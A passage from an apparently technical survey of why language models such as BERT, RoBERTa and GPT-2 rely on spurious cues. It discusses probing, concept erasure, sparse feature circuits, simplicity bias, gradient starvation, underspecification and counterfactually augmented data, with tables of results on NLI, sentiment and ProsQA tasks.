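The NLI result is no better as evidence that information is missing, because the refit may have failed. Kirichenko and colleagues had improved accuracy on the worst group for the same task with the same kind of model. Even when they took the balanced examples from the training data, as Ravuru and Srivastava did, accuracy on that group reached 71.5%. Ravuru and Srivastava then tried Kirichenko's fitting procedure on their own groups, and BERT's accuracy on MNLI was 51.5%, 72.1% and 79.7% in three runs that differed only in their random starting values. With that much variation, the results are better evidence about the fitting than about what BERT represents.

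The evidence from RoBERTa is cleaner because the same procedure kept its MNLI accuracy above 87% in all three runs. Its average on HANS was 75.1%, compared with 74.5% before, so a stable new last layer made little difference there. The balanced examples may have lacked the rare constructions that HANS also tests.

Comparing the refit with reweighted training doesn't locate the fault either, because the two methods differ in more than which layers they train. When Ravuru and Srivastava trained all of BERT on the balanced groups without the auxiliary model, it scored 56.8% on HANS, so unfreezing the network accounts for only about 4 of the 12.6 points. Even with the best method, BERT was right on only 19% of the pairs in which the hypothesis copies an unbroken stretch of the premise but doesn't follow from it.

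The refit did reduce BERT's response to the cues. The average effect of removing a pattern fell by 62%, compared with 52% for a version of the auxiliary-model method that raised HANS accuracy to 63.8%. A smaller response to a cue evidently doesn't guarantee better answers. It may not mean that the model relies on the cue less, either, since a classifier that has become less confident overall will also show smaller changes in probability.

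### Probing for a feature

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the property is decodable. Refitting the network's last layer is a special case of probing in which the property is the correct label.

Kirichenko and colleagues used a probe to test whether an easy cue can stop a network from learning a harder feature. They joined two pictures to make each image. The top half showed a 0 or a 1, and the bottom half, which determined the label, showed one of two other digits, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. When the top half matched the label in every training image, the network relied on it completely and scored 0% on its worst group, where the top half did not match the label. A probe could still recover the bottom half with high accuracy when it showed digits or clothes, but not when it showed cars or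 trucks.

They take this as evidence that networks represent the harder feature even when they ignore it. Their own control weakens this claim for the case where the cue matches the label in every training image. They trained a network on the top digits alone, so it had no reason to learn about the bottom half, and fitted a probe to it in the same way. The probe scored 92.5% on digits, 92.1% on clothes and 61.4% on vehicles. With a perfect cue, the probe on the network trained on complete pictures clearly beat this control only on digits, where it scored 99%. For clothes, the probe may just have used general information about shapes. When the cue matched the label in only 95% or 99% of training images, the probe beat the control on all three. A few counterexamples in the training data were apparently enough for the network to learn the harder feature.

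A probe can also decode a feature that the model doesn't use for its task. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained some NLI models on data divided by a grammatical property, such as tense or whether the subject is singular, so that the property couldn't help them choose a label. Probes recovered the property about as accurately from these models as from models that could use it. The models were older designs than BERT, but the same reasoning applies to newer ones. A probe that detects the reversed opinion in an edited review would show that the model has retained the information, but not whether its answer depends on it.

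### Erasing a direction

To find out whether the answer depends on a feature, researchers can remove it from the representation and see what changes. The simplest method fits a linear probe for the feature, with weights v, and subtracts the part of h that lies along v:

h − (v · h / ‖v‖²) v

*Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) explains that one subtraction is often not enough, so iterative null-space projection repeatedly trains a linear probe to predict the feature and subtracts the direction it finds, until a linear probe can no longer predict the feature. A later method, *LEACE* (2023), computes the erasure with a single formula and guarantees that no linear classifier can recover the feature.

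Ravuru and Srivastava used LEACE to erase the cues they had found BERT and RoBERTa using on NLI. If the models had only been relying too much on word overlap, this should have improved their accuracy on HANS without reducing it on ordinary pairs. BERT's accuracy did rise from 9.5% to 50.2% on HANS pairs where the hypothesis reuses the premise's words but doesn't follow from it. But it fell from nearly 100% to 72.2% on HANS pairs where the hypothesis does follow, and by about 15 points on MNLI. RoBERTa's accuracy on the entailed HANS pairs fell to 59.0%. The erasure seems to have made both models less likely to answer "entailment" in general.

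The likely reason is that word overlap and entailment are correlated in the training data. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) gives the example of an invented vocabulary in which knowing the verb usually tells you whether it is singular or plural. Erasing everything that predicts the verb's number would then also erase which verb it is. Similarly, erasing all linear information about overlap can remove evidence of entailment. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) examines this problem for negation in NLI by varying how strongly negation correlates with the label.

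Sentiment is an even clearer case. Removing words like "excellent" from IMDb reviews had hardly changed BERT's probabilities, because the reviews still contained other praise. When Ravuru and Srivastava erased the corresponding directions from BERT's representation, accuracy fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. This removed much of what distinguishes praise from complaint, but it also left BERT with representations that no actual review would produce.

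Almost any interference with a network makes it worse, so a loss of accuracy after erasure isn't enough to show that the network used the feature. *LEACE* therefore includes a control that removes the same number of randomly chosen directions. Ravuru and Srivastava report no such control, so we can't tell how much of BERT's 15-point loss on MNLI comes from removing these particular cues.

### Sparse feature circuits

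Erasure requires someone to name the cue in advance. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, started from the network's own features and asked which of them affect the answer. A single number inside a network rarely has a clear meaning, so they trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the numbers x at a given point as

x = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and fᵢ is how active that feature is. Training keeps most of the fᵢ at zero, which makes the few active features easier to interpret. ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce.

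The next step measures how much each feature matters. For some measure m of the network's output, the effect of a feature is

m(with fᵢ set to 0) − m(normally)

There are too many features to switch off one at a time, so Marks and colleagues estimate these effects from gradients, which describe how m changes when a feature changes slightly. The features with the largest effects, and the connections between them, form the circuit.

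The researchers tried this on a classifier built on Pythia-70M, a small language model with 70 million weights, that had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly and the groups could not be balanced. The researchers looked at the texts that activated each of the circuit's 67 features, judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero.

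The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. If P is the share of answers that match the profession and G is the share that match the gender, then accuracy on biographies where gender points to the wrong profession is P − G + 0.5. The third column is calculated with this formula, which follows from the design of Marks and colleagues' test but isn't from them.

| Classifier | Matches profession (P) | Matches gender (G) | Right when gender misleads | Worst group |
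|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.5% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 84.5% | 76.0% |
| Removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 91.1% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 93.6% | 91.9% |

The original classifier followed gender in about three-quarters of the misleading cases. Removing the features raised its accuracy on these cases by 60 points before any retraining. So the classifier already gave weight to information about profession, but gender outweighed it. A successful refit would be weaker evidence of this, because refitting might give weight to information that the old last layer had ignored.

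The experiment was easy in some respects. Marks and colleagues had built the dataset around gender, so they knew which features to look for, whereas the method is meant for cues that no one has named. The biographies also described different people, and no one had edited them to change only the profession.

Their method should suit edited examples well. Given a pair of inputs, it replaces a feature's value in one with its value in the other, rather than setting it to zero. For example, the pair might differ in having "teacher" or "teachers", which changes the correct verb from "is" to "are". With an original review and its edited version, one could copy values from the edited review into the network's processing of the original, layer by layer. If copying values in at an early layer shifts the answer but the edit itself doesn't, something else in the edited review must be counteracting them.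 Each copied value is one that the network produces on a real text, though the combination of values may not be.

### A stored answer against the text

In a large language model, the competing information may be an answer learned in training instead of a cue in the text. Researchers study this by giving the model text that contradicts a fact it learned. For example, a passage might say that the capital of France is Lyon, followed by a question about what the passage says. This input is a contrary-to-fact premise and not an edited example, but the model's output can similarly follow either the text or the answer learned in training.

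According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), when the text and a model's stored knowledge give different answers, which one the model follows depends mainly on how firmly training has fixed the stored answer. Llama followed the text in 84.6% of cases for the least certain facts and 53.8% for the most certain. All five models in the study showed the same trend. If it carries over to edited examples, models should fail more often on edited versions of famous problems than on edited versions of obscure ones.

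Studies of the network's internals concentrate on attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to the current position. Jin and colleagues identified "memory heads", which mostly promote the stored answer, and "context heads", which mostly promote the one in the text. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) recounts that they could make a model favour memory or context by removing selected heads. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) confirmed an earlier finding that strengthening or weakening particular heads changes how often a model gives the factual answer. These results suggest that the information is present in the network but outweighed, at least in the cases the researchers examined.

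The heads are less specialised than their names suggest. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, their influence varied with the subject of the fact, especially in larger models. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites a more serious problem: Li and colleagues found in 2025 that a head can switch from one role to the other when the degree of conflict changes slightly. Adjusting a single head may therefore fix one prompt and fail on the next. This matters for edited examples because they differ from their originals by only a few words.

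Minder and colleagues found a simpler mechanism, which *To Copy or Not to Copy* also describes. Adjusting a single direction in one layer made a model rely more on the text or more on its memory. But they had first trained their models on a task that required choosing between the two, so the mechanism may be partly a result of that training.

Experiments on heads and layers also need a way to tell whether an intervention has changed which answer the model favors or has just damaged the model. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) switches off some of a model's layers and counts how often it then gives neither the stored answer nor the one in the text. A rise in such answers would suggest damage rather than a shift between the two answers.

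### In what sense the network is still a black box

Researchers can measure how much of a network's behaviour a circuit explains. Marks and colleagues fix everything outside the circuit C at its average value and compute

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every part fixed at its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the whole model. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with a distant subject, they labelled a circuit of 86 parts by hand. It scored 0.21. Larger circuits do better, but people then have more parts to interpret, and some of those parts are the unexplained remainders ε, which make up 1% to 15% of the variation in the model's internal numbers. Removing the remainders from the main stream of information between layers severely disrupted the model.

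The score also leaves out the earliest layers, because parts there respond to particular words and a new sentence may contain different ones. Even one simple behaviour can involve several mechanisms. When Pythia-70M continues a numbered sequence, some features represent the general idea of "the next one" and others respond to a specific repeated pattern. A circuit found on one kind of example can therefore leave out mechanisms the model uses on the other kind.

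Once researchers have identified a possible cue, they can often show that the network represents it and that changing it changes the answer. But they can't yet start with a wrong answer to an edited example, find everything that caused it, and know that the same causes will apply to the next edit.

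## Why training can settle on the wrong features

A network can contain the right information and still give more weight to a cue such as gender, as the classifier that distinguished professors from nurses did. Researchers have proposed several reasons why training might produce this weighting.

According to the noisy-feature account, the model detects the relevant feature imperfectly, so using a spurious cue as well improves its accuracy on the training data. Simplicity bias means that trained networks tend to rely on the simplest predictive feature and neglect others, even when they predict the label just as well. Underspecification means that many models fit the training and test data equally well but behave differently on other data, so chance can decide which one training produces.

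These accounts lead to different expectations about more data, larger models and repeated training runs.

| Account | More data from the same source | A larger model | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy features | Helps if the model learns the relevant feature better | Helps for the same reason | Fail in the same way |
| Simplicity bias | Little help while the cue still fits nearly every example | Little help | Fail in the same way |
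| Underspecification | Little help, because the same models still fit equally well | No clear prediction | Fail in different ways |

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) point out that if the training data conflict with what we want from the model, two identically trained models should show the same defects. The last column draws on their paper, and the other columns are inferences from the accounts. A real failure may have several causes at once.

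### When a cue makes up for noisy features

The noisy-feature account comes from the toy case of Kaushik and colleagues, in which noise in the measurement of opinion (x₁) shifts weight to genre (x₂). In their causal version, the text determines the label, as it does when an annotator reads a review, and a hidden common cause z links the two features:

z → x₁ → y and z → x₂

x₁ = bz + noise, x₂ = cz + noise, y = ax₁ + noise

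Ordinary regression on the two features gives them the weights

β₁ = [Var(x₂)·Cov(x₁, y) − Cov(x₁, x₂)·Cov(x₂, y)] / D

β₂ = [Var(x₁)·Cov(x₂, y) − Cov(x₁, x₂)·Cov(x₁, y)] / D

where D = Var(x₁)·Var(x₂) − Cov(x₁, x₂)².

Now let a, b, c and all the noise variances equal 1. Each feature has variance 2, the covariance between them is 1, and their covariances with the label are 2 for opinion and 1 for genre. If the model sees opinion only through a measurement with extra noise of variance s, the variance of x₁ rises to 2 + s and nothing else changes. The weights become

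β₁ = 3 / (3 + 2s) and β₂ = s / (3 + 2s)

These formulas give the earlier weights of 1 on opinion and 0 on genre without measurement noise, and 0.6 and 0.2 at s = 1. At s = 3, both weights are 1/3. As s grows without limit, the weight on opinion approaches 0 and the weight on genre approaches 1/2.

Suppose a review measures 1 on opinion and 2 on genre, and an editor changes the opinion to −1 but leaves the genre alone. All three models give the original review a score of 1. After the edit, the model trained without noise gives −1. At s = 1 the score is −0.2, which is barely on the right side of zero. At s = 3 it is 0.33, so the predicted label doesn't change.

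Kaushik and colleagues also consider an anticausal version, in which the label comes first. A reviewer's sentiment y produces the opinion words, and a second hidden attribute q, such as the genre of the film, produces the genre words:

z → y → x₁ and z → q → x₂

Here the genre words get some weight even without measurement error, because opinion words are always an imperfect record of what the reviewer felt, so anything else that correlates with the sentiment adds information. The table shows the weights in both versions, again with every coefficient and every other noise variance equal to 1.

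| Measurement noise s | Causal: opinion | Causal: genre | Anticausal: opinion | Anticausal: genre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

Regression would find these same weights with unlimited data, so collecting more examples can't change them unless it also reduces s. More examples might reduce s if, as Kaushik and colleagues argue, the "noise" in text comes from learning features from too few examples. The first measurements on edited reviews give this only mixed support, since more training reviews narrowed the Bi-LSTM's loss but hardly changed BERT's.

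### Replacing words with random ones

The linear model also predicts the effect of adding noise to the other feature, genre. If opinion already has noise of variance 1, adding noise of variance 3 to genre raises the weight on opinion from 0.60 to 0.64 and lowers the weight on genre from 0.20 to 0.07. Kaushik and colleagues tested this on real text. They replaced some of the words in the 1,707 original training reviews with random ones, choosing either words that editors had changed to reverse the opinion or words that editors had left alone. If the edited words correspond to x₁, adding noise to them should make a classifier rely more on the rest of the review and do worse on reviews from other sources. Adding noise to the rest should hurt performance on those reviews less, or even improve it.

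The table shows accuracy before any replacement and after the researchers replaced every word of one kind. Guessing would score 50%. The test reviews themselves contain no random words.

| Test data | SVM: no noise | SVM: edited words replaced | SVM: other words replaced | BERT: no noise | BERT: edited words replaced | BERT: other words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original IMDb reviews | 87.8 | 76.7 | 78.0 | 87.4 | 69.0 | 71.3 |
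| Edited IMDb reviews | 51.8 | 17.1 | 74.3 | 82.2 | 31.8 | 81.0 |
| Amazon reviews | 73.2 | 46.5 | 76.9 | 76.2 | 56.1 | 61.8 |
| Tweets | 62.5 | 50.1 | 66.4 | 76.4 | 52.6 | 58.7 |
| Yelp reviews | 79.9 | 51.5 | 81.4 | 83.7 | 52.3 | 70.1 |

The results for the support vector machine (SVM) match the prediction well. Its accuracy on the original reviews fell by about 10 points with either kind of noise. But on Yelp, it fell by 28.4 points when the noise replaced the edited words and rose by 1.5 when the noise replaced the others. The contrast is even clearer on the edited reviews, where a classifier that could learn only from the surrounding text scored 17.1% because the associations it had learned now pointed to the wrong label.

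BERT fits the theory less well. Its accuracy on all three outside sources fell whichever words the researchers replaced, though it fell further when they replaced the edited ones. When they replaced only 10% of the unedited text with random words, BERT's accuracy on edited reviews rose from 82.2% to 92.8%. That gain may not support the theory, because another test produced a similar one. When the researchers replaced 10% of the words to which a Bi-LSTM had given most attention, BERT's accuracy rose to 91.2% on edited reviews and from 87.4% to 93.0% on the originals. A little noise may simply help BERT, or the run without noise may have been a poor one.

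That comparison was part of a wider check on whether automatic methods could replace human editors. Attention scores, which show how heavily a network weights each word, did not produce the pattern. The support vector machine's accuracy on Yelp fell from 79.9% to 75.9% when random words replaced those with high attention, and to 74.4% when they replaced the rest. The words that a network attends to evidently do not correspond to x₁.

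The pattern was also weaker with a second set of film reviews, in which annotators had highlighted the words that justified the label. There the support vector machine lost 16.9 points on Yelp when noise replaced the highlighted words and 14.6 when it replaced the others. In NLI, BERT lost between 21 and 32 points on the edited pairs and on MNLI when noise replaced the marked words, and 2 to 6 points when it replaced the unmarked words. But the researchers had kept only pairs with at least ten marked words, so noise in the marked words usually replaced much more of the text. They suggest this is why the marked words mattered more even on ordinary test pairs.

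Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge a gap between messy text and a model with a few neatly separated variables, and they say that closing it will take more theory and more experiments. They don't claim that the model fully explains the effects of edited data. It does show that a learner can come to rely on a spurious cue because the cue helps it predict, even when the learning procedure has no defect.

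### A preference for the simplest feature

Training can also go wrong when the cue adds nothing. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which several features each predict the label perfectly and differ only in how simple they are. They measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. A linear feature needs one piece, because positive examples lie on one side of a cut and negative examples on the other. A feature that arranges the examples in five alternating bands needs four.

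One dataset has 50 features: one linear and 49 complex, with five bands each. A network could use all of them, which would make its decision boundary much harder to cross by accident. To find out which features trained networks used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which breaks its connection with the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling the other 49 all at once changed neither their accuracy nor their confidence. The same happened with 249 complex features and a network 2,000 units wide. When the researchers removed the linear feature, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the complex features and reached 100% accuracy, so those features were not too hard to learn.

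They repeated the experiment with pictures that stack a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a car or truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of these designs could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it was given only the vehicles. Swapping the car for a truck would not change such a network's output, which is the most extreme form of undersensitivity.

Shah and colleagues also prove this result for a network with one hidden layer, trained on a simplified version of the data with one linear feature, one three-band feature and many irrelevant ones. After training, the network's weight on the linear feature is roughly √d times its weight on the three-band feature, where d is the number of inputs.

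These results are consistent with the noisy-feature account, since a network that already has a perfect feature gains no accuracy from a second one. Another experiment by Shah and colleagues contradicts it. They blurred the linear feature so that it could predict the label with at most 95% accuracy, while seven-band features still predicted it perfectly. A learner that weighted features by how much they improve its predictions would have switched to the seven-band features, which allowed 100% accuracy. The networks still relied only on the linear feature and scored about 95% on new examples. They scored between 98% and 100% on their training examples, so they had apparently memorised most of the examples that the linear feature got wrong instead of learning the better rule. Neither larger networks (up to 300 units wide and two layers deep) nor an extensive search over training settings fixed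 this.

Shah and colleagues use simplicity bias to explain failures under distribution shift, but their explanation also assumes that spurious features are simple, which they only hypothesize. That assumption is doubtful for the standard example in film reviews. "Horror" and "dull" are both single words, so by any ordinary measure they are equally simple, and simplicity bias gives no reason to prefer one to the other. The assumption is much more plausible in NLI, where noticing "not" in a hypothesis is easier than working out how two sentences relate. Consistent with this, BERT's accuracy fell much more on pairs with revised premises than on film reviews.

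The extreme version is too strong even in NLI, because BERT did far better on revised premises than a network that ignored the premise could have. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the early demonstrations relied on partly artificial data because no one had a general, rigorous definition of a feature. They supply one, but only for networks with one hidden layer. Without a definition that applies to text, researchers can easily call a feature simple after finding that a model uses it.

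Simplicity bias can do harm even without a spurious cue. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that a model can perform worse on one group of examples than on another just because that group is more complex for the model, even with balanced data and no obvious shortcut. So a model might do badly on edited examples because they are more complex, whatever cues it has learned.

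### How an easy feature can stop a harder one from developing

Gradient starvation is a proposed mechanism for this kind of neglect. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. It follows from cross-entropy, the usual training penalty. If the model gives probability p to the correct one of two labels, the strength with which the example pushes the model's score in the right direction is

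1 − p

When the model gives the correct label a probability p of 0.5, the example pushes the model's output toward that label with a strength of 0.5. Once the model has learned an easy cue that raises p to 0.99, the strength falls to 0.01. The example then teaches the model almost nothing about a more reliable feature, even if the example contains one.

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki and colleagues, 2020) gives this idea a formal definition. Let sᵢ be the strength of feature i in the training data and zⱼ* the network's response to feature j at the end of training. Feature i starves feature j if

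dzⱼ* / d(sᵢ²) < 0

so that making i stronger leaves the network less responsive to j. The paper proves that this happens when two features of unequal strength occur together in the same examples. The proof assumes two labels, two features and a network so wide that its output is approximately a linear function of its weights.

A small experiment illustrates the effect without these assumptions. Researchers trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two curved clusters of points. When the clusters overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After the researchers moved the clusters just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training and the usual adjustments did not change this.

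Pezeshki and colleagues then tested a remedy they call spectral decoupling, which adds a penalty for large outputs:

(λ/2) · ‖ŷ‖²

Here ŷ is the list of scores the network gives to the training examples. The penalty stops the network from becoming very confident, so p stays further from 1 and every example keeps contributing to the gradient. If starvation causes a failure, the penalty should reduce that failure.

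In one test, networks had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, and each digit was red or green. Colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of training images, depending on the batch, but in only 10% of test images. On the test images, an ordinary network scored 23.7%, one with the new penalty scored 68.4%, and one trained on grey images scored 73.0%. The ordinary network and the one with the penalty both scored 9.4% on coloured images with no digit, so both had learned to use colour. But the network with the penalty made less confident predictions from colour, so the shape of the digit could override them.

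The improvement is real, but it isn't good evidence that starvation caused the original failure. The researchers had deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so shape could predict the label with at most 75% accuracy, less than colour could. Even a learner with no bias would therefore follow colour when the two disagreed in training, and fail on the test images. Pezeshki and colleagues also chose the settings for every method using test performance, and they say the results should be read only as showing how much control the penalty can give.

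Their experiment on photographs of celebrities is closer to a natural case. Networks had to distinguish blond hair from dark hair, and only 0.85% of the training pictures showed blond men. With the new penalty, accuracy on blond men rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. This version of the penalty had two settings for each hair colour, so it could have worked partly by making the network more likely to predict "blond" in general.

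The paper also points out that starvation can be useful when the dominant feature is predictive in the test data too, because neglecting weaker features protects the network from learning patterns that occur by chance in the training set.

For text, the formula 1 − p implies that starvation is likely only when a cue predicts the right label for nearly every example it appears in. If 80% of reviews containing "horror" are negative, a model that has learned only this will give a favourable review containing the word a 0.2 probability of being positive, and will get a push of 0.8 from it. Such reviews keep pushing the model to learn words of praise, so a cue this weak can't starve the opinion words for long, though one that is right 99% of the time could.

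### Training runs that differ only by chance

Training the same network again does not always produce the same failure, although the accounts so far all predict that it will. McCoy, Min and Linzen trained BERT on MNLI 100 times for *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the runs started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the random starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. Their accuracy was between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI pairs, but it ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% on HANS pairs whose hypothesis swaps the subject and object of the premise, so that the premise does not entail it.

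D'Amour and colleagues see this kind of spread as a sign of underspecification. Training selects a model by its error on data like the training data, so if many models have nearly the same error, nothing in the procedure favours those with the right rule. They contrast this with structural failures, where the right rule can't achieve the best score. For example, a network for diagnosing skin cancer learned to rely on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink may reflect knowledge that isn't in the picture, so the most accurate model on that data has to use it, and every run should learn to use it.

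The 100 BERT runs seem to fall into two groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* describes one that used grammar with some success on HANS pairs with word overlap, and another that treated sentences more or less as unordered bags of words. It also reports a finding by Juneja and colleagues (2022) that the two groups occupy separate basins. A basin is a region of weight settings where the training penalty is low, and moving from one basin to another means passing through settings where it is higher. A run that heads into the wrong basin therefore tends to stay there. McCoy and colleagues think a network with few built-in biases can probably settle in many such low points equally easily, and that stronger biases may be needed to make runs more alike.

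Chance can't be the whole explanation, because even the best of the 100 runs got a third of the swapped pairs wrong. If chance alone determined whether a run learned a rule based on grammar or one based on word overlap, some runs should have done about as well on HANS as on MNLI. Something common to all the runs must have biased them towards overlap, and the random differences determined how strongly each was biased. The removal tests by Ravuru and Srivastava also suggest a common bias, since BERT used the same nine patterns in all three training runs.

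Runs can also differ in test accuracy only because the test set is small. Two runs may score differently on a few hundred examples but have the same accuracy over the whole population those examples were drawn from. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this effect from real differences between runs on MRPC, a paraphrase recognition task, by training two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. For the smaller BERT, the standard deviation of test error between runs was 0.80 percentage points, but it would be an estimated 0.21 on an unlimited test set. For the larger BERT, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the variation came from real differences between runs.

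The range from 0% to 66% is too wide to be due to sampling chance. But a difference of a point or two between two BERT runs on the 488 edited film reviews may be. The results also don't support the hope that larger models will be more consistent, at least when fine-tuning is as unstable as it was for the larger BERT.

Underspecification means that accuracy on ordinary data does not determine which features a network learns, but it does not explain why a given training run settled on the features it did. It also means that a researcher who trains one network and finds that it fails on edited examples has learned about that network, but needs several more runs to learn anything about the training procedure.

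### Pretraining and rare counterexamples

Kaushik and colleagues first guessed that BERT did well on edited film reviews because its pretraining data included text in which the spurious associations didn't hold, but they later left it to future work to explain why pretrained models are less susceptible to such associations. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), Tu, Lalwani and colleagues argue instead that pretrained models learn better from the few examples in the task's own training data where the spurious association fails, such as sentence pairs with high word overlap and no entailment.

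If pretraining had already taught the model that the cue is unreliable, the model should resist the cue even without such counterexamples. If pretraining only helps the model learn from counterexamples, then without them it should do no better than a network trained from scratch. Tu and colleagues found the second result on NLI and paraphrase recognition, where the pretrained models did as badly as the others when counterexamples were scarce.

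This fits well with the gradient starvation account, since counterexamples keep contributing to the gradient after the model has learned the cue. It also agrees with Kirichenko's experiments with stacked images, where a probe found clear signs of the harder feature once the cue failed in as few as 1% of training images. More data from the same source may therefore help a pretrained model, because it adds counterexamples even though their share stays the same.

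However, the idea doesn't readily explain BERT's losses on revised premises. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis gets about 31% of SNLI pairs wrong, so the half a million training pairs should include many in which hypothesis cues mislead. Some of those errors will be on pairs with no cue, and training on these doesn't help the model learn not to rely on one. To tell whether the idea applies here, researchers would need to count the pairs in which a strong cue points to the wrong label.

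### Losing the response to edits during training

Most studies examine a network only after training. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) saved copies of small language models throughout training and tested each copy on edited puzzles from the ProsQA dataset. Each puzzle gives statements such as "Every A is a B" and asks which of two categories something belongs to. Finding the answer requires following a chain of statements. The researchers changed one statement so that the chain led to the other category, then used a search program to confirm that the correct answer had changed. This worked for 405 of the 500 test puzzles.

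The main experiment used a method called COCONUT to train GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights. The model first learns to write out every step of its reasoning. Each later stage of training replaces one more written step with a list of internal numbers that the model feeds back to itself. For 345 puzzles, the researchers also made an edit that left the answer unchanged. The table gives accuracy on both edited versions after different numbers of epochs, or passes through the training data.

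| Edit | Epoch 15 | Epoch 16 | Epoch 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer stays the same | 79.4% | 86.7% | 96.8% |
| Answer changes | 62.6% | 43.2% | 20.9% |

The model's accuracy on the unedited puzzles rose steadily from 79.5% to 96.5%. But over the same period, the number of puzzles it answered correctly both before and after an edit that changed the correct answer fell from 220 to 65 out of 405. The number it answered correctly before the edit but got wrong afterward by giving the same answer rose from 41 to 326.

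The researchers caution that a model can solve puzzles whose edits preserve the answer by ignoring the edits, so the difference between the two rows doesn't show that it handles edited puzzles well in general. It may have trouble generalising to puzzles whose answer changes. But difficulty alone should lower accuracy on a two-choice question only to about 50%, and 20.9% is far lower.

Among the puzzles the model got right in their original form, the share on which it followed the edit fell most sharply between epochs 15 and 16, when the researchers removed the third written step. They trained a second copy for six more epochs before removing that step. The share stayed between 64% and 69% during those six epochs, then fell from 65% to 44% as soon as the step was gone. The timing of the fall therefore depended on when they removed the step, rather than simply on how long the model had trained.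 In three runs with different random seeds, the share fell by 31, 45 and 39 points at the same transition, so chance doesn't explain the fall.

Whether a model follows an edit seems to depend heavily on what the training penalty covers. A GPT-2 trained to write out all its steps got 75.6% of the original puzzles right and followed the edit in 72.5% of those. One trained to give only the answer got 80.2% right and followed the edit in 0.3%. The second model must have predicted the answer in some way that did not depend on the edited statement, and a penalty on the answer alone did not discourage this. The study doesn't identify what the model used, so we can't say whether it was a simple feature of the kind Shah and colleagues describe.

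The researchers also tried to restore some of what the method had removed by adding a penalty that trained each list of internal numbers to predict the next category in the chain. By the end of training, the model followed 30% of edits with the penalty, compared with 10% without it, but still ignored most of them. Accuracy on the original puzzles was also higher with the penalty, at 96% compared with 90%.

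The decline may not extend to other tasks. The researchers had no label-changing edits for school mathematics problems, so they replaced all of the model's internal reasoning steps with random noise and measured how often its answer changed. When the problems offered two answer choices, the share of answers that changed fell from 32% to 10% over training, and on ProsQA it fell from 14% to zero. But when a separately trained model had to write out the numerical answer, the share rose from 64% to 87%. A choice between two answers may leave more room for shortcuts, but the models also had different starting points, so the comparison can't show that the answer format caused the difference.

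## Training on edited examples as a test of the explanation

If a spurious cue makes a model fail on edited examples, the failure should disappear when the cue stops predicting the label in the training data. Researchers can test this with counterfactually augmented data (CAD). An original "horror" review and its edited version both contain the word but have opposite labels, so across such pairs "horror" predicts neither label. Kaushik and colleagues point out that, in the noisy-feature model, genre then gets no weight even if the model measures opinion badly.

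If the explanation is correct, training on counterfactually augmented data (CAD) should raise accuracy on edited examples, and it should raise accuracy on out-of-domain data more than training on the same number of ordinary examples would. The second prediction is needed because a model could do better on edited examples just by learning how the editors write.

### Film reviews

Kaushik and colleagues trained their five classifiers on about 3,400 reviews, either all original or half original and half edited. The arrows in the table go from all-original training to mixed training.

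| Classifier | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 85.1% → 83.7% | 54.3% → 87.3% |
| Naive Bayes | 82.4% → 86.1% | 48.2% → 91.2% |
| Bi-LSTM | 80.4% → 81.5% | 59.6% → 92.0% |
| ELMo with LSTM | 82.4% → 85.0% | 61.1% → 92.0% |
| BERT | 90.2% → 88.5% | 86.1% → 95.1% |

The first prediction clearly holds, and the cost is small. BERT's loss on the original reviews is about eight reviews out of 488.

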